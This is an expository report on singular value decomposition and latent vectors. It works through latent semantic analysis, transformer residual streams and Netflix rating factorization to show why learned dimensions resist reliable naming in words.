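# Singular value decomposition, latent vectors and the limits of putting them into words

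## What a learned vector is and what singular value decomposition does

A latent vector is a list of numbers that a computer system has learned to use to represent something, such as a word, a document, a film, a chess position, or a state that the system passes through while it works. Search engines, recommendation services and language models all calculate with these lists, which range from a few dozen entries to tens of thousands. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the system better at its task, which is usually something like predicting the next word of a text or the rating a viewer will give a film. Nothing in this procedure requires the seventeenth number to mean "vehicle" or "written in French", and it usually doesn't match anything people have a word for.

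Researchers try to put such lists into words anyway. One of the oldest tools they use is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table of numbers into a ranked set of directions. You can do it by hand on a table with nine entries and see exactly what it keeps and drops, and how little that depends on what the numbers mean.

### Vectors, angles and axes

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. If the word *car* occurs twice in one document, once in a second and never in a third, its vector is (2, 1, 0). Each document has its own axis, the direction along which its count is measured. In the same documents, the vector for *truck* might be (1, 2, 0) and the vector for *flower* (0, 0, 2). These numbers are counted rather than learned, but the arithmetic is the same for learned vectors.

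Comparing two vectors starts with their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For *car* and *truck* it is 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is √5 for both words. Cosine similarity, as Evangelopoulos (2013) defines it in *Latent semantic analysis*, is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. *Car* and *truck* score 4/5, or 0.8. *Car* and *flower* share no document and score 0, which means their vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). Two vectors that point the same way score 1 whatever their lengths, so a word that occurs ten times as often as another, in the same proportions across documents, counts as identical to it. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for similarity. Evangelopoulos reports that different studies of word and document vectors have used thresholds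 of 0.65, 0.40 and as low as 0.18.

A rotation turns the axes without changing the lengths of vectors or the angles between them. Turning the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees changes *car* from (2, 1, 0) to (2.12, −0.71, 0) and *truck* from (1, 2, 0) to (2.12, 0.71, 0). The third entries are still 0 only because the third axis did not move. The dot product is still 4 and the cosine still 0.8, and any other calculation that depends only on lengths and angles also gives the same answer. So a single entry of a vector means something only relative to an axis, and there is no particular reason to expect it to mean anything if the axis was chosen arbitrarily.

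### Why single numbers are vague

The simplest way to store concepts in a network is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations* and argued instead for distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. This helps a network generalise. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions adjusts connections that the gorilla pattern also uses, so it becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, the designer would have to build in this generalisation separately.

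Another, less intuitive benefit is precision. A set of on-off units can record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions. If each unit covers its own small cell, accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units. If the units instead cover large overlapping zones of radius r, accuracy grows in proportion to the number of units times r to the power k − 1. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate. Each active unit then gives less information about the position, but the combination of active units locates the point far more precisely. The scheme fails when the space contains many points at once, so it suits cases where few of the possible features are present together. Language models appear to rely on the same condition to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

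Hinton and colleagues call a unit that stands for one concept a "handle" to which one can attach the concept's name. Such units also let the person who built the network know what its parts stand for. Hinton and colleagues granted that attaching an arbitrary name to a distributed pattern seems harder, but they also showed that networks can store arbitrary associations with fewer units when the patterns are distributed. The difficulty of naming patterns is therefore mostly a problem for the person interpreting the network, which runs well without handles.

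### Inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current language models. It first looks up an embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is a latent vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer then reads the vector at each token position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is any vector that the network computes at one layer while processing one input. The state of the residual stream after the twentieth layer is therefore an activation, and it changes with the surrounding text even when the token is the same. Some layers move information between positions,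 so the vector at one word can contain information about the words before it. At the end, the network multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with that vector, and the scores determine how probable each token is as the next one.

The axes of the residual stream are close to arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They first replaced one small operation that depended on the axes, then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, which changed all 1,280 coordinates. The model's average prediction error, about 3.02 on the scale they used, barely changed, and training the same model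 from a different random start changes it more.

In the unrotated model, however, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values, which shouldn't happen if the axes were nothing special. The three researchers ruled out the obvious explanations, including rounding error, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the existing axes differently from any others, even though the model doesn't need those particular axes. This is a reason to be careful with a coordinate that stands out, because its size may come from the optimiser.

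### The decomposition

If the given axes are arbitrary, one can look for better ones in the data. The SVD writes any table of numbers X as a product of three matrices:

X = UΣVᵀ

If the rows of X represent terms and its columns represent documents, each column of U is a direction in the space of terms. It assigns a number to every term, has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others. The columns of V are directions of the same kind for documents, and the raised T means that V's rows and columns are swapped. The columns of U and V are called singular vectors. Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal in descending order, and zeros everywhere else. Each singular value pairs one term direction with one document direction.

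The product can be read as a sum of tables, or layers. Each entry in the first layer is the first singular value times the term's number in the first term direction times the document's number in the first document direction. The second layer uses the second singular value and the second pair of directions, and so on, until the layers add up to X exactly.

X is also an operation that takes a vector with one number per document and returns a vector with one number per term. The document directions are then inputs and the term directions are outputs. In terms of the SVD, multiplying a vector by X means measuring the vector along each input direction, multiplying each measurement by the corresponding singular value, and adding that much of the matching output direction to the result. This description applies to any matrix, including those inside a neural network, where there are no documents.

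The SVD is so widely used because it gives the best approximation of a table by one of lower rank, as Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (1936). A table's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values, or equivalently the number of layers needed to build it. Eckart and Young measured the distance between two tables as the sum of squared differences between matching entries, with every entry counting equally. They showed that the table of rank k closest to X must share its directions with X. The squared error then reduces to the sum of squared differences between the two tables' singular values, and only k of the approximation's values can differ from zero. The error is therefore smallest when the approximation keeps the k largest singular values of X and sets the rest to zero. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of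 the discarded values. No other table of rank k is as close to X unless the last value kept equals the first one dropped.

### Car, truck and flower

Here are the three words again as a table.

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| truck | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| flower | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To find the singular vectors, look for inputs that the table merely stretches. Equal amounts of documents 1 and 2 give equal amounts of *car* and *truck*, three times as large. Document 3 alone gives *flower*, twice as large. Document 1 minus document 2 gives *car* minus *truck*, at its original size. So the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, and the term directions, scaled to length 1, are

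- (0.707, 0.707, 0), or "car plus truck", with singular value 3
- (0, 0, 1), or "flower", with singular value 2
- (0.707, −0.707, 0), or "car minus truck", with singular value 1.

The document directions have the same numbers, because this table happens to be symmetric.

Keeping the first two singular values and dropping the third removes a layer with entries of 0.5 for *car* in document 1 and *truck* in document 2, and −0.5 for *car* in document 2 and *truck* in document 1. *Car* and *truck* both become (1.5, 1.5, 0), while *flower* stays at (0, 0, 2). The squares of the original entries add up to 14, as do the squares of the singular values (9 + 4 + 1). The approximation retains 13 of the 14.

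By squared error, this is the best copy possible, but the missing fourteenth is the entire difference between a car and a truck. Their cosine similarity has risen from 0.8 to 1, and nothing computed from the reduced table can separate them. Whether this is a problem depends on what the table is for. Merging the two may help someone searching for texts about vehicles, and the use of SVD on real collections of documents relies on such mergers. However, someone who wants to hire a truck needs the distinction that was lost.

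We can call the largest direction in the example "vehicle", but a small change to the counts can make that label no longer fit. If *flower* occurred 3 times in document 3 instead of 2, the singular values would be 3, 3 and 1. When the top two values tie like this, the SVD determines the plane that their directions span but not the axes within it. One valid pair of axes is "vehicle" (0.707, 0.707, 0) and "flower" (0, 0, 1). Another is "vehicle plus flower" (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) and "vehicle minus flower" (0.5, 0.5, −0.707), provided that the document directions change to match. Both pairs rebuild the table equally well, so a program can correctly return either one.

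If we keep two singular values, the best approximation is still unique, because we keep both of the tied values. If we keep only one, it is no longer unique, since a table with only the vehicles, a table with only the flower, and a table built from either mixture all have the same squared error, 10 out of 19.

Exact ties are rare in real data, so near-ties are a bigger worry. Suppose *flower* stays at 3 and we add 0.01 to each of the four empty cells where a vehicle word meets document 3 or *flower* meets documents 1 and 2. (Fractional counts are normal in practice, because most systems weight the raw counts.) The top singular values become about 3.014 and 2.986, which breaks the tie and makes the pair of mixtures the unique answer. Adding the 0.01 to *flower*'s own count instead would have made the pair with obvious names the unique answer. So a change too small for any reader to notice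 decides whether the axes correspond to words.

The SVD chooses axes by size and orthogonality, without regard to meaning. When a direction matches a concept, it is because the concept happened to account for much of the table and to lie at right angles to the others. "Car minus truck" is the direction left at right angles to the other two. It isn't a concept anyone uses, and no document can contain a word a negative number of times. Its sign is also arbitrary, since "truck minus car" works equally well if the document direction is flipped too. Other factorisations don't require orthogonal axes, but their results are less unique.

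Eckart and Young already asked whether each component might be a real factor. Their tables held many people's scores on a set of mental tests, so a component could represent an ability, with one set of numbers for how much of it each person has and another for how much each test demands. They called this interpretation hypothetical and suggested checking it by giving the same tests to two groups of people and decomposing the two tables separately. If both yield the same test directions, within reasonable error, the interpretation is appropriate. This is still a sensible check, and it needs the second table because decomposing the first can't provide evidence for the interpretation. When singular values are nearly equal, however, two groups that differ only by chance could produce quite different axes.

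### What counts as a translation

In the rest of this report, a translation is a human-readable match for a vector: a word, a list of words, a label on a direction, or a whole description. We test a translation by how much of the vector it recovers and whether it is true.

The usual measure of how well a set of vectors has been rebuilt is the share of variance explained. It is calculated by dividing the sum of the rebuilt vectors' squared errors by the sum of the original vectors' squared distances from their average, then subtracting the result from 1. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a score of 1 as perfect recovery and 0 as no better than predicting the average every time. Anything worse than that gets a negative score.

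The fraction of variance explained differs from the 13/14 above because it measures the entries from their average instead of from zero. The average of the three original word vectors is (1, 1, 0.67), and their squared distances from it add up to 6.67. The approximation with two singular values has a squared error of 1, so it explains 1 − 1/6.67 = 0.85 of the variance. The same approximation scores 0.93 when measured from zero, so it matters which measure a paper reports. You can't tell from either number that the approximation has lost the distinction between *car* and *truck*.

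The same three vectors also show why neither test is enough alone. Suppose we translate *car* and *truck* as "vehicle" and *flower* as "flower", and someone who knows the table rebuilds each vector from its label. Their best guess for "vehicle" is (1.5, 1.5, 0). The labels are true, and the share explained is 0.85. If we translate all three as "noun", the labels are still true, but the best guess is always the average, so the share explained is 0. If we swap the original labels, so that *car* and *truck* are "flower" and *flower* is "vehicle", every label is false, but the share explained is still 0.85 if the person rebuilding the vectors has learned the swapped code.

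The last case matters because researchers can train a system on recovery alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method in which one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. A high score shows that the text carries information about the vector, but not that the information is in what the sentences mean to a human reader.

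Whether a description is true therefore has to be checked separately, and this is harder for some vectors than others. For a row of a word table, one can open the documents and see whether they are about vehicles. For an activation deep inside a transformer, one can compare the description with the input text, but the input alone can't settle any claims about what the model is computing. To test those, one has to change the activation along the direction in question and see whether the output changes as the description implies.

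## Latent semantic analysis of documents

Treating *car* and *truck* as the same word is a nuisance for someone who wants to hire a truck, but it helps a search engine find relevant texts that use different words from the searcher's. People often choose different words for the same thing. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) cites the team's earlier research, in which two people naming the same well-known object picked the same main keyword less than 20% of the time. A search that matches words literally therefore misses many relevant documents. It also returns irrelevant ones, because a word such as *chip* has several meanings.

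Deerwester and colleagues treated this as a statistical problem and assumed that each document contains a somewhat haphazard sample of the words that fit its topic. If 95 of the 100 documents that contain *access* also contain *retrieval*, the absence of *retrieval* from the other five may be an accident, and a search for *retrieval* should probably return them too. The SVD extends this kind of inference to all the words in a collection at once. Applying the SVD to word counts is usually called latent semantic analysis (LSA), or latent semantic indexing when the purpose is search.

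### From word counts to a ranked list

A search with LSA has six steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each document. This gives a table with a row for every word and a column for every document, and it discards word order.
2. Weight the counts, so that a word found everywhere matters less than one confined to a few documents. A common method multiplies each count by log(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of documents and *n* the number that contain the word.
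3. Decompose the table with the SVD.
4. Keep the 100 or so largest singular values with their directions, and drop the rest. Each word and each document now has a vector of about 100 numbers.
5. Place the query in the same space by adding up the vectors of its words, as if it were a very short document.
6. Rank the documents by their cosine similarity to the query.

Deerwester and colleagues skipped the weighting in their own tests, along with other standard refinements, to see what the decomposition could do unaided.

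The fourth step lets a search find documents that don't contain the query's words. In the original table, a query and a document with no word in common always have a cosine of 0. After the reduction, each word's vector depends on every cell of the table, so two texts can end up close together because their words appear in similar contexts in other documents. The reduced table reproduces the counts less accurately, which Deerwester and colleagues wanted because they thought some of the zeros should be ones and some of the ones zeros. They had no theory of how many dimensions to keep, so they tried several numbers and chose the one that gave the best search results, which isn't necessarily the one that reproduces most of the table.

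### Nine titles and a query

"Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis" gives a small example using the titles of nine technical memos, five about how people use computers (c1 to c5) and four about the mathematics of graphs (m1 to m4). Twelve words occur in more than one title, so the table of word counts has twelve rows and nine columns. The example keeps only the table's two largest singular values, 3.34 and 2.54.

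The query is "human computer interaction". *Interaction* is not among the twelve words, so the query's coordinates are the sum of those for *human*, (0.22, −0.11), and *computer*, (0.24, 0.04), which is (0.46, −0.07). The coordinates of each title below are its entries in the two document directions, multiplied by the corresponding singular values. The cosines are calculated from the published figures, which are given to two decimals.

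| | Title | Words shared with the query | Coordinates | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Human machine interface for Lab ABC computer applications | human, computer | (0.67, −0.15) | 1.00 |
| c2 | A survey of user opinion of computer system response time | computer | (2.04, 0.43) | 0.94 |
| c3 | The EPS user interface management system | none | (1.54, −0.33) | 1.00 |
| c4 | System and human system engineering testing of EPS | human | (1.80, −0.58) | 0.99 |
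| c5 | Relation of user-perceived response time to error measurement | none | (0.94, 0.28) | 0.90 |
| m1 | The generation of random, binary, unordered trees | none | (0.00, 0.48) | −0.15 |
| m2 | The intersection graph of paths in trees | none | (0.03, 1.12) | −0.12 |
| m3 | Graph minors IV: Widths of trees and well-quasi-ordering | none | (0.07, 1.57) | −0.11 |
| m4 | Graph minors: A survey | none | (0.27, 1.35) | 0.04 |

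Literal matching would return c1, c2 and c4. LSA ranks all five computing titles well ahead of the graph titles, and c3, which shares no word with the query, scores as high as c1, the title that contains both *human* and *computer*. This is because the words in c3 occur with the query's words in other titles. *Interface* occurs with *human* and *computer* in c1, *user* and *system* occur with *computer* in c2, and *system* and *EPS* occur with *human* in c4.

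Multiplying the reduced matrices back together recovers the original table only approximately, since the two dimensions retain 57% of its sum of squares. The entry for *human* in c3 rises from 0 to 0.38, as intended, but the entry for *human* in c1, which contains the word, falls from 1 to 0.16. One can also read the rebuilt column for c3 as a translation of its vector into words. The highest entries are *system* (1.05), *user* (0.61) and *EPS* (0.51), which all appear in the title. However, *human*, *response* and *time*, which are not in the title, come next at 0.38, ahead of the title word *interface* at 0.33. The list therefore conveys the topic fairly well but is a poor guide to what the title says.

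Deerwester and colleagues chose these titles and words so that two dimensions would be enough. The example illustrates the mechanism, but evidence that it works has to come from document collections that were not chosen to suit it.

### Tests on real collections

They ran two such tests, each with 100 dimensions. The usual measures are precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the search returns. Precision normally falls as recall rises further down the list, so they averaged precision over nine levels of recall.

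On MED, a set of 1,033 medical abstracts with 30 queries, average precision was 0.51 for LSA and 0.45 for literal matching on the same words. On CISI, a set of 1,460 information science abstracts with 35 queries, both methods scored 0.11, while an existing search system called SMART scored 0.14. SMART reduces words to their stems, so that *index* and *indexing* count as the same term. When Deerwester and colleagues gave LSA the same stemmed words, it also scored 0.14, so the decomposition did not improve precision on CISI with or without stemming.

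The researchers themselves qualified their good result on MED. The compilers of MED seem to have built it from keyword searches for the same 30 queries, so its documents probably fall into unusually separate groups. In *Taking a New Look at the Latent Semantic Analysis Approach*, Jessup and Martin (2005) used weighted counts to repeat the MED test and to test two other collections. When a search had returned half of the relevant documents, LSA with 100 dimensions raised precision on MED from 50% to 69%. On 1,238 articles about cystic fibrosis, it raised precision from 17% to 21% at that point but lowered it from 45% to 40% nearer the top of the list. On 424 articles from *TIME* magazine, every reduction they tried lowered precision at the halfway point, by less than 2 percentage points with 50 or more dimensions and from 18% to 13% with only 10. They found no support for the common claim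 that LSA improves on literal matching by 30% on average.

LSA did help where it is supposed to, with relevant documents that share no content words with the query. Of the 696 pairs of a MED query and a document relevant to it, 100 had no content word in common. LSA raised these documents by an average of 188 places in the ranking, but raised relevant documents that did share words with the query by an average of less than one. Jessup and Martin pointed out that this doesn't show that LSA has learned synonyms, because texts can use different words for many other reasons.

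Their figures also cast doubt on the idea that the reduction only removes noise. The singular values of the MED table decline smoothly, with no gap to mark where the noise might begin. The 100 dimensions that worked best on MED retain only about 38% of the table's sum of squares, so they reproduce the original table poorly, yet they work better for search than the original does.

### Why the dimensions can stay unnamed

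Deerwester and colleagues called the dimensions "artificial concepts" but wrote, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors". They also didn't rotate the dimensions to make them more meaningful. They wanted to represent documents in a way that avoided the ambiguity of words, and they didn't need to describe that representation in words afterwards.

Search works without named axes because it uses only the cosines between vectors, which don't change when the axes are rotated. Two sets of axes that differ by a rotation would return the same documents in the same order, even if one set had 100 obvious names and the other had none. Good search results therefore can't be evidence for the labels, however natural they look.

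Deerwester and colleagues described earlier work from 1963 in which Borko and Bernick sorted documents using 21 factors chosen because people could interpret them. Other attempts had used 7 or 13 dimensions. On MED, average precision rose from 0.25 with 10 dimensions to 0.52 with 100, so the earlier results may have been unimpressive partly because the researchers kept too few dimensions. Slow computers were also a major reason. Still, someone who keeps only the dimensions they can interpret is likely to discard many that would improve the search.

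### The synonym test

A vocabulary test makes it easier to see how many dimensions word meaning takes up. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied LSA to passages from 30,473 encyclopedia articles, averaging about 150 words each. Their table had 60,768 rows, one for each word that occurred in at least two passages. They replaced each word's count in a passage with the logarithm of one plus that count, then divided the result by the word's entropy, which is large for words spread evenly over many passages.

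Landauer and Dumais then tested LSA on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, in which the test-taker chooses which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word. LSA's answer was the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector. With about 300 dimensions it got 64.4% right, while applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so Landauer and Dumais also reported scores corrected to run from 0 for guessing to 100% for a perfect result. LSA's corrected score was 52.5%.

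The corrected score was 13% with only two or three dimensions, between 45% and 53% over a fairly broad range around 300, and lower again beyond that. With no reduction, it was 16%. Landauer and Dumais couldn't explain a dip at 200 dimensions. They also found the best number by trying many on the test itself, which slightly inflates the top score, but that can't account for a threefold improvement over no reduction. The rise up to 300 dimensions and the fall beyond it were still clear when they left the peak out of the calculation.

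So the few largest dimensions don't hold the information that separates a synonym from three wrong answers. Perfect names for the first three would explain very little of what LSA gets right. The other 297 could still have names. Landauer and Dumais allowed that a theory with enough independent and meaningful features could be equivalent to LSA, and a person could in principle work through 300 labels. But most of those labels would have to be good to explain LSA's results.

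The number of dimensions also affects which word is closest to a text. Evangelopoulos compared the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's description of a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail to the words *librarian* and *farmer* in an LSA space built from school reading. With 5 dimensions, the description had a cosine of 0.73 with *librarian* and 0.51 with *farmer*. With 20 dimensions, the cosines were 0.05 and 0.52. With 50 or more, neither word was close. Evangelopoulos suggested that the first five dimensions reflect a stereotyped view of the world. That may be right, but a comparison based on five numbers is coarse, and the match with *librarian* in this single example could be accidental.

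### Naming a dimension

The simplest way to name a dimension is to list the words with the largest values on it. In the example with nine titles, the top words are *system* (0.64), *user* (0.40) and *EPS* (0.30) on the first dimension, and *graph* (0.62), *trees* (0.49) and *minors* (0.45) on the second. "Computer use" and "graph theory" are reasonable labels.

The appendix to the example also gives the third dimension, which the two-dimensional map leaves out. Its largest positive values are for *system* (0.36), *EPS* (0.33), *human* (0.29), *trees* (0.23) and *graph* (0.22). At the negative end are *response* and *time* (−0.43 each) and *user* (−0.34). One could call it "testing systems as opposed to measuring response times", which fits the titles c4, c2 and c5 well enough, but *trees* and *graph* do not fit that label. The dimension is simply the next largest direction at right angles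 to the first two, and its singular value of 2.35 is only slightly less than the second dimension's 2.54. A list of only the top positive words would also leave out half of the contrast.

The alternative is to rotate the dimensions before listing the words. Varimax, a procedure from factor analysis in the social sciences, rotates the axes so that, as far as possible, a few words have large loadings on each axis and the rest have loadings near zero. Before rotation, a word's loading on a dimension is its number on that dimension multiplied by the dimension's singular value. Varimax uses the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings on each axis, summed over all axes.

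In the table of *car*, *truck* and *flower* with tied singular values, for example, the squared loadings are 2.25, 2.25 and 4.5 on both the "vehicle plus flower" and "vehicle minus flower" axes. The variance of the squared loadings, summed over the two axes, is 2.25. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the squared loadings to 4.5, 4.5 and 0 on one axis and 0, 0 and 9 on the other, which raises the total variance to 22.5. Varimax therefore selects the "vehicle" and "flower" axes, without any information about what the words mean. Its usefulness for naming axes depends on people finding short lists of words easier to name than long ones, which is usually true, although a short list can still contain unrelated words.

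Evangelopoulos tried varimax on 15 abstracts from a cognitive science journal, five each on decision making, linguistics and philosophy. He kept three dimensions and rotated them. The words with the highest loadings, cut to their stems, were

- *decision* (1.00), *individu* (0.37), *make* (0.35) and *research* (0.35)
- *languag* (0.84), *system* (0.36), *grammar* (0.35) and *acquisi* (0.31)
- *concept* (0.67), *represent* (0.39), *theori* (0.35), *mental* (0.29) and *philosophi* (0.26).

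The rotated axes are easy to match to the three subjects. Each abstract had a loading above 0.3 on the axis for its own subject and none above 0.26 on the other two. Varimax thus makes each text load mainly on one axis. It doesn't change the similarities between texts, so anyone who uses LSA for search can label the axes without affecting the search results.

The example is favourable, because one could choose three dimensions only by already knowing that there were three subjects. Evangelopoulos also printed only the rotated loadings, so a reader can't tell how much clearer they are than the original ones. The labels were less reliable on three abstracts he had held back. The abstracts on second-language learning and philosophy loaded highest on the right axes, but the one on values and preferences, which belongs to decision making, loaded 0.09 on the linguistics axis and 0.08 on the decision-making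 axis. Among the five philosophy abstracts, the one in which *philosophi* had by far the greatest weight had the lowest loading on the philosophy axis. "Philosophy" is a fair summary of the words on that axis, but a text's loading doesn't measure how philosophical it is.

### Two calculations with one name

So far, a document's coordinates have been its numbers in the document directions multiplied by the singular values. Emms and Maldonado-Guerra, in *Latent Ambiguity in Latent Semantic Analysis?*, pointed out that many researchers skip the multiplication and still call the result latent semantic analysis. The scaled version represents document *i* by row *i* of VΣ, and the unscaled version by row *i* of V. A query with word counts *q* becomes *q*U in the scaled version and *q*UΣ⁻¹ in the unscaled one, which divides each coordinate by the corresponding singular value. Emms and Maldonado-Guerra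 listed three widely cited papers for each version, and found passages in the work of Deerwester and colleagues that fit both. They concluded that the original map of the nine titles places the documents by the scaled version and the query by the unscaled one.

Dividing the coordinates by unequal numbers stretches the space rather than rotating it, so angles and distances change. Emms and Maldonado-Guerra gave the example of three points *a* = (0, 8), *b* = (4, 8) and *c* = (4, 0), where *b* is closer to *a* than to *c*. After the horizontal coordinates are divided by 2 and the vertical ones by 8, the points become (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 0), and *b* is closer to *c*.

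In the search for "human computer interaction", switching to the unscaled version lowers the cosine of c2 from 0.94 to 0.89 and that of c5 from 0.90 to 0.84. Both titles now fall below the 0.9 cutoff that Deerwester and colleagues set for "near". They used the example to show that two titles, one of them c5, could be retrieved without sharing a word with the query. The order of the titles hardly changes here, but it can in a larger collection.

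A fixed cosine cutoff is a bad idea for other reasons too. In nearly 1.4 million query-document comparisons, Jessup and Martin found no cosine above 0.68, and 96% were below 0.1. For one query on MED, the four best matches were all relevant even though the highest cosine was 0.019. The cosines were low partly because they divided by the full length of the query, including the part outside the dimensions they kept. Applied to the nine titles, the same formula would give c3 a cosine of 0.33 instead of 1.00 without changing the ranking. They recommended judging each cosine relative to the highest one for that query.

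To compare two words or two documents, one multiplies their coordinates by the singular values. Deerwester and colleagues showed that the dot product of a word and a document matches the rebuilt table only if one multiplies both sets of coordinates by the square roots of the singular values instead. No single map is right for both kinds of comparison, so the word that looks nearest to a document on a map of documents may not be the one that LSA associates with it most strongly.

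Emms and Maldonado-Guerra also tested the two versions on telling apart the senses of a word, which has always been hard for LSA. LSA gives each word one vector, so the vector for *bank* averages its river and money senses and may resemble neither. To get around this, they treated every occurrence of *hard*, *interest*, *line* and *serve* as a small document made of the 20 or so words around it. They reduced these documents with the SVD, sorted them into as many clusters as the word had senses, and compared the clusters with senses that people had assigned by hand. The scaled version was clearly more accurate at every number of dimensions they tried. They didn't conclude that it is better in general, because the SVD guarantees only the closest copy of the table and doesn't determine which scaling puts the right neighbours together.

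## Film ratings and the freedom to choose axes

In latent semantic analysis, each axis comes with a list of words that suggest a name for it. A table of film ratings contains only the number of stars each person gave each film, so someone who knows the films has to name the axes.

The best-known table of this kind comes from the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict about 3 million more ratings with at least 10% less error than its own system. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explained the method behind most of their entry, which was then leading the contest.

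### A rating as a dot product

The method gives every user and every film a latent vector, typically with 20 to 100 entries, one for each of what Koren and colleagues call factors. A film's entries measure how much of each factor the film has, and a user's entries measure how much the user likes films high in each factor. The dot product of the two vectors predicts how far above or below a baseline the user will rate the film.

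The baseline is the part of the predicted rating that doesn't depend on the match between this user and this film. In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and a critical user called Joe gives 0.3 less than the average user, so Joe's baseline for *Titanic* is 3.9. If we invent the vectors (1, 1) for *Titanic* and (0.6, 0.2) for Joe, their dot product is 0.8, and adding it to the baseline gives a predicted rating of 4.7.

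Training starts from arbitrary vectors and goes through the known ratings one at a time. If Joe gave *Titanic* 5 stars, the prediction was 0.3 too low. The program multiplies this error by a small constant, then adds that multiple of the film's vector to Joe's vector and the same multiple of Joe's vector to the film's. With a constant of 0.1, Joe moves to (0.63, 0.23) and *Titanic* to about (1.02, 1.01), which raises the prediction to 4.77. Alternatively, the program can hold all the film vectors fixed and solve for the best user vectors, then hold the user vectors fixed and solve for the best film vectors, repeating both steps until the error stops falling.

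People often call this method "SVD", but the textbook SVD needs a complete table, and about 99% of the cells in the Netflix table were empty, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). An empty cell means that nobody knows what the user would think of the film, whereas a zero in a table of word counts records that the word doesn't appear in the document. Earlier systems filled the empty cells with guesses, but the SVD counts errors in every cell equally, so it would mostly have fitted the guesses.

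Koren and colleagues instead minimised the error on the known ratings alone, plus a penalty:

sum over known ratings of (rating − *q*·*p*)² + λ(‖*q*‖² + ‖*p*‖²)

Here *q* is the film's vector, *p* is the user's, ‖*q*‖² is the squared length of *q*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the vector of a user who had rated only a few films would fit those ratings too closely and predict others badly. Unlike the textbook SVD, the formula neither requires the factors to be orthogonal nor ranks them by size.

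### A map with named axes

Koren and colleagues plotted selected films on the first two factors from a decomposition of the Netflix data. They described one end of the first axis as lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, and the other end as dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*. The second axis ran from quirky, critically acclaimed independent films (*Punch-Drunk Love*, *I Heart Huckabees*) to formulaic mainstream ones (*Armageddon*, *Runaway Bride*).

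They wrote that anyone familiar with the films could see clear meaning in these factors, and the groupings do look far from random. However, the name of the first axis combines seriousness, genre, audience and the sex of the lead. Earlier in the article, an invented map used to explain the method had separate axes for "serious versus escapist" and "male versus female", but the real data did not separate these qualities so neatly.

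*Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were also next to each other on the map. Koren and colleagues explained that both are highly regarded classics by famous directors, and added that the third factor separates them. Their explanation may well be right, but people can find something in common between almost any two films after seeing them side by side. Such an explanation would be more convincing if it had predicted the position of a film that wasn't yet on the map.

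The models' accuracy doesn't support the names either. The factor models had typical errors of about 0.91 stars or less, compared with 0.95 for Netflix's own system, and they kept improving as Koren and colleagues added factors, up to 1,500 in the largest. Two named axes therefore describe only a small part of what such a model uses. Some of the accuracy doesn't depend on tastes. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a commentary on the contest, reproduces a statement in which the winners described a model that used information such as how many ratings a user gave on a particular day, but not which users like which films. The model was useless for making recommendations, but it predicted ratings more accurately than the system Netflix had at the start of the contest.

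### What the predictions leave open

There is a more basic reason why good predictions can't support the names. Put the user vectors in the rows of a matrix P and the film vectors in the rows of Q, so that the table of predicted departures from the baseline is PQᵀ. Now take any invertible matrix R, which is one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace P with PR and Q with QR⁻ᵀ, where R⁻ᵀ is the inverse with its rows and columns swapped. Then

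(PR)(QR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = PRR⁻¹Qᵀ = PQᵀ

The predictions all stay the same, although every entry of every vector may have changed. With 50 factors, R has 2,500 entries, and we can choose them almost freely. However many ratings we have, they give us no basis for preferring one choice over another.

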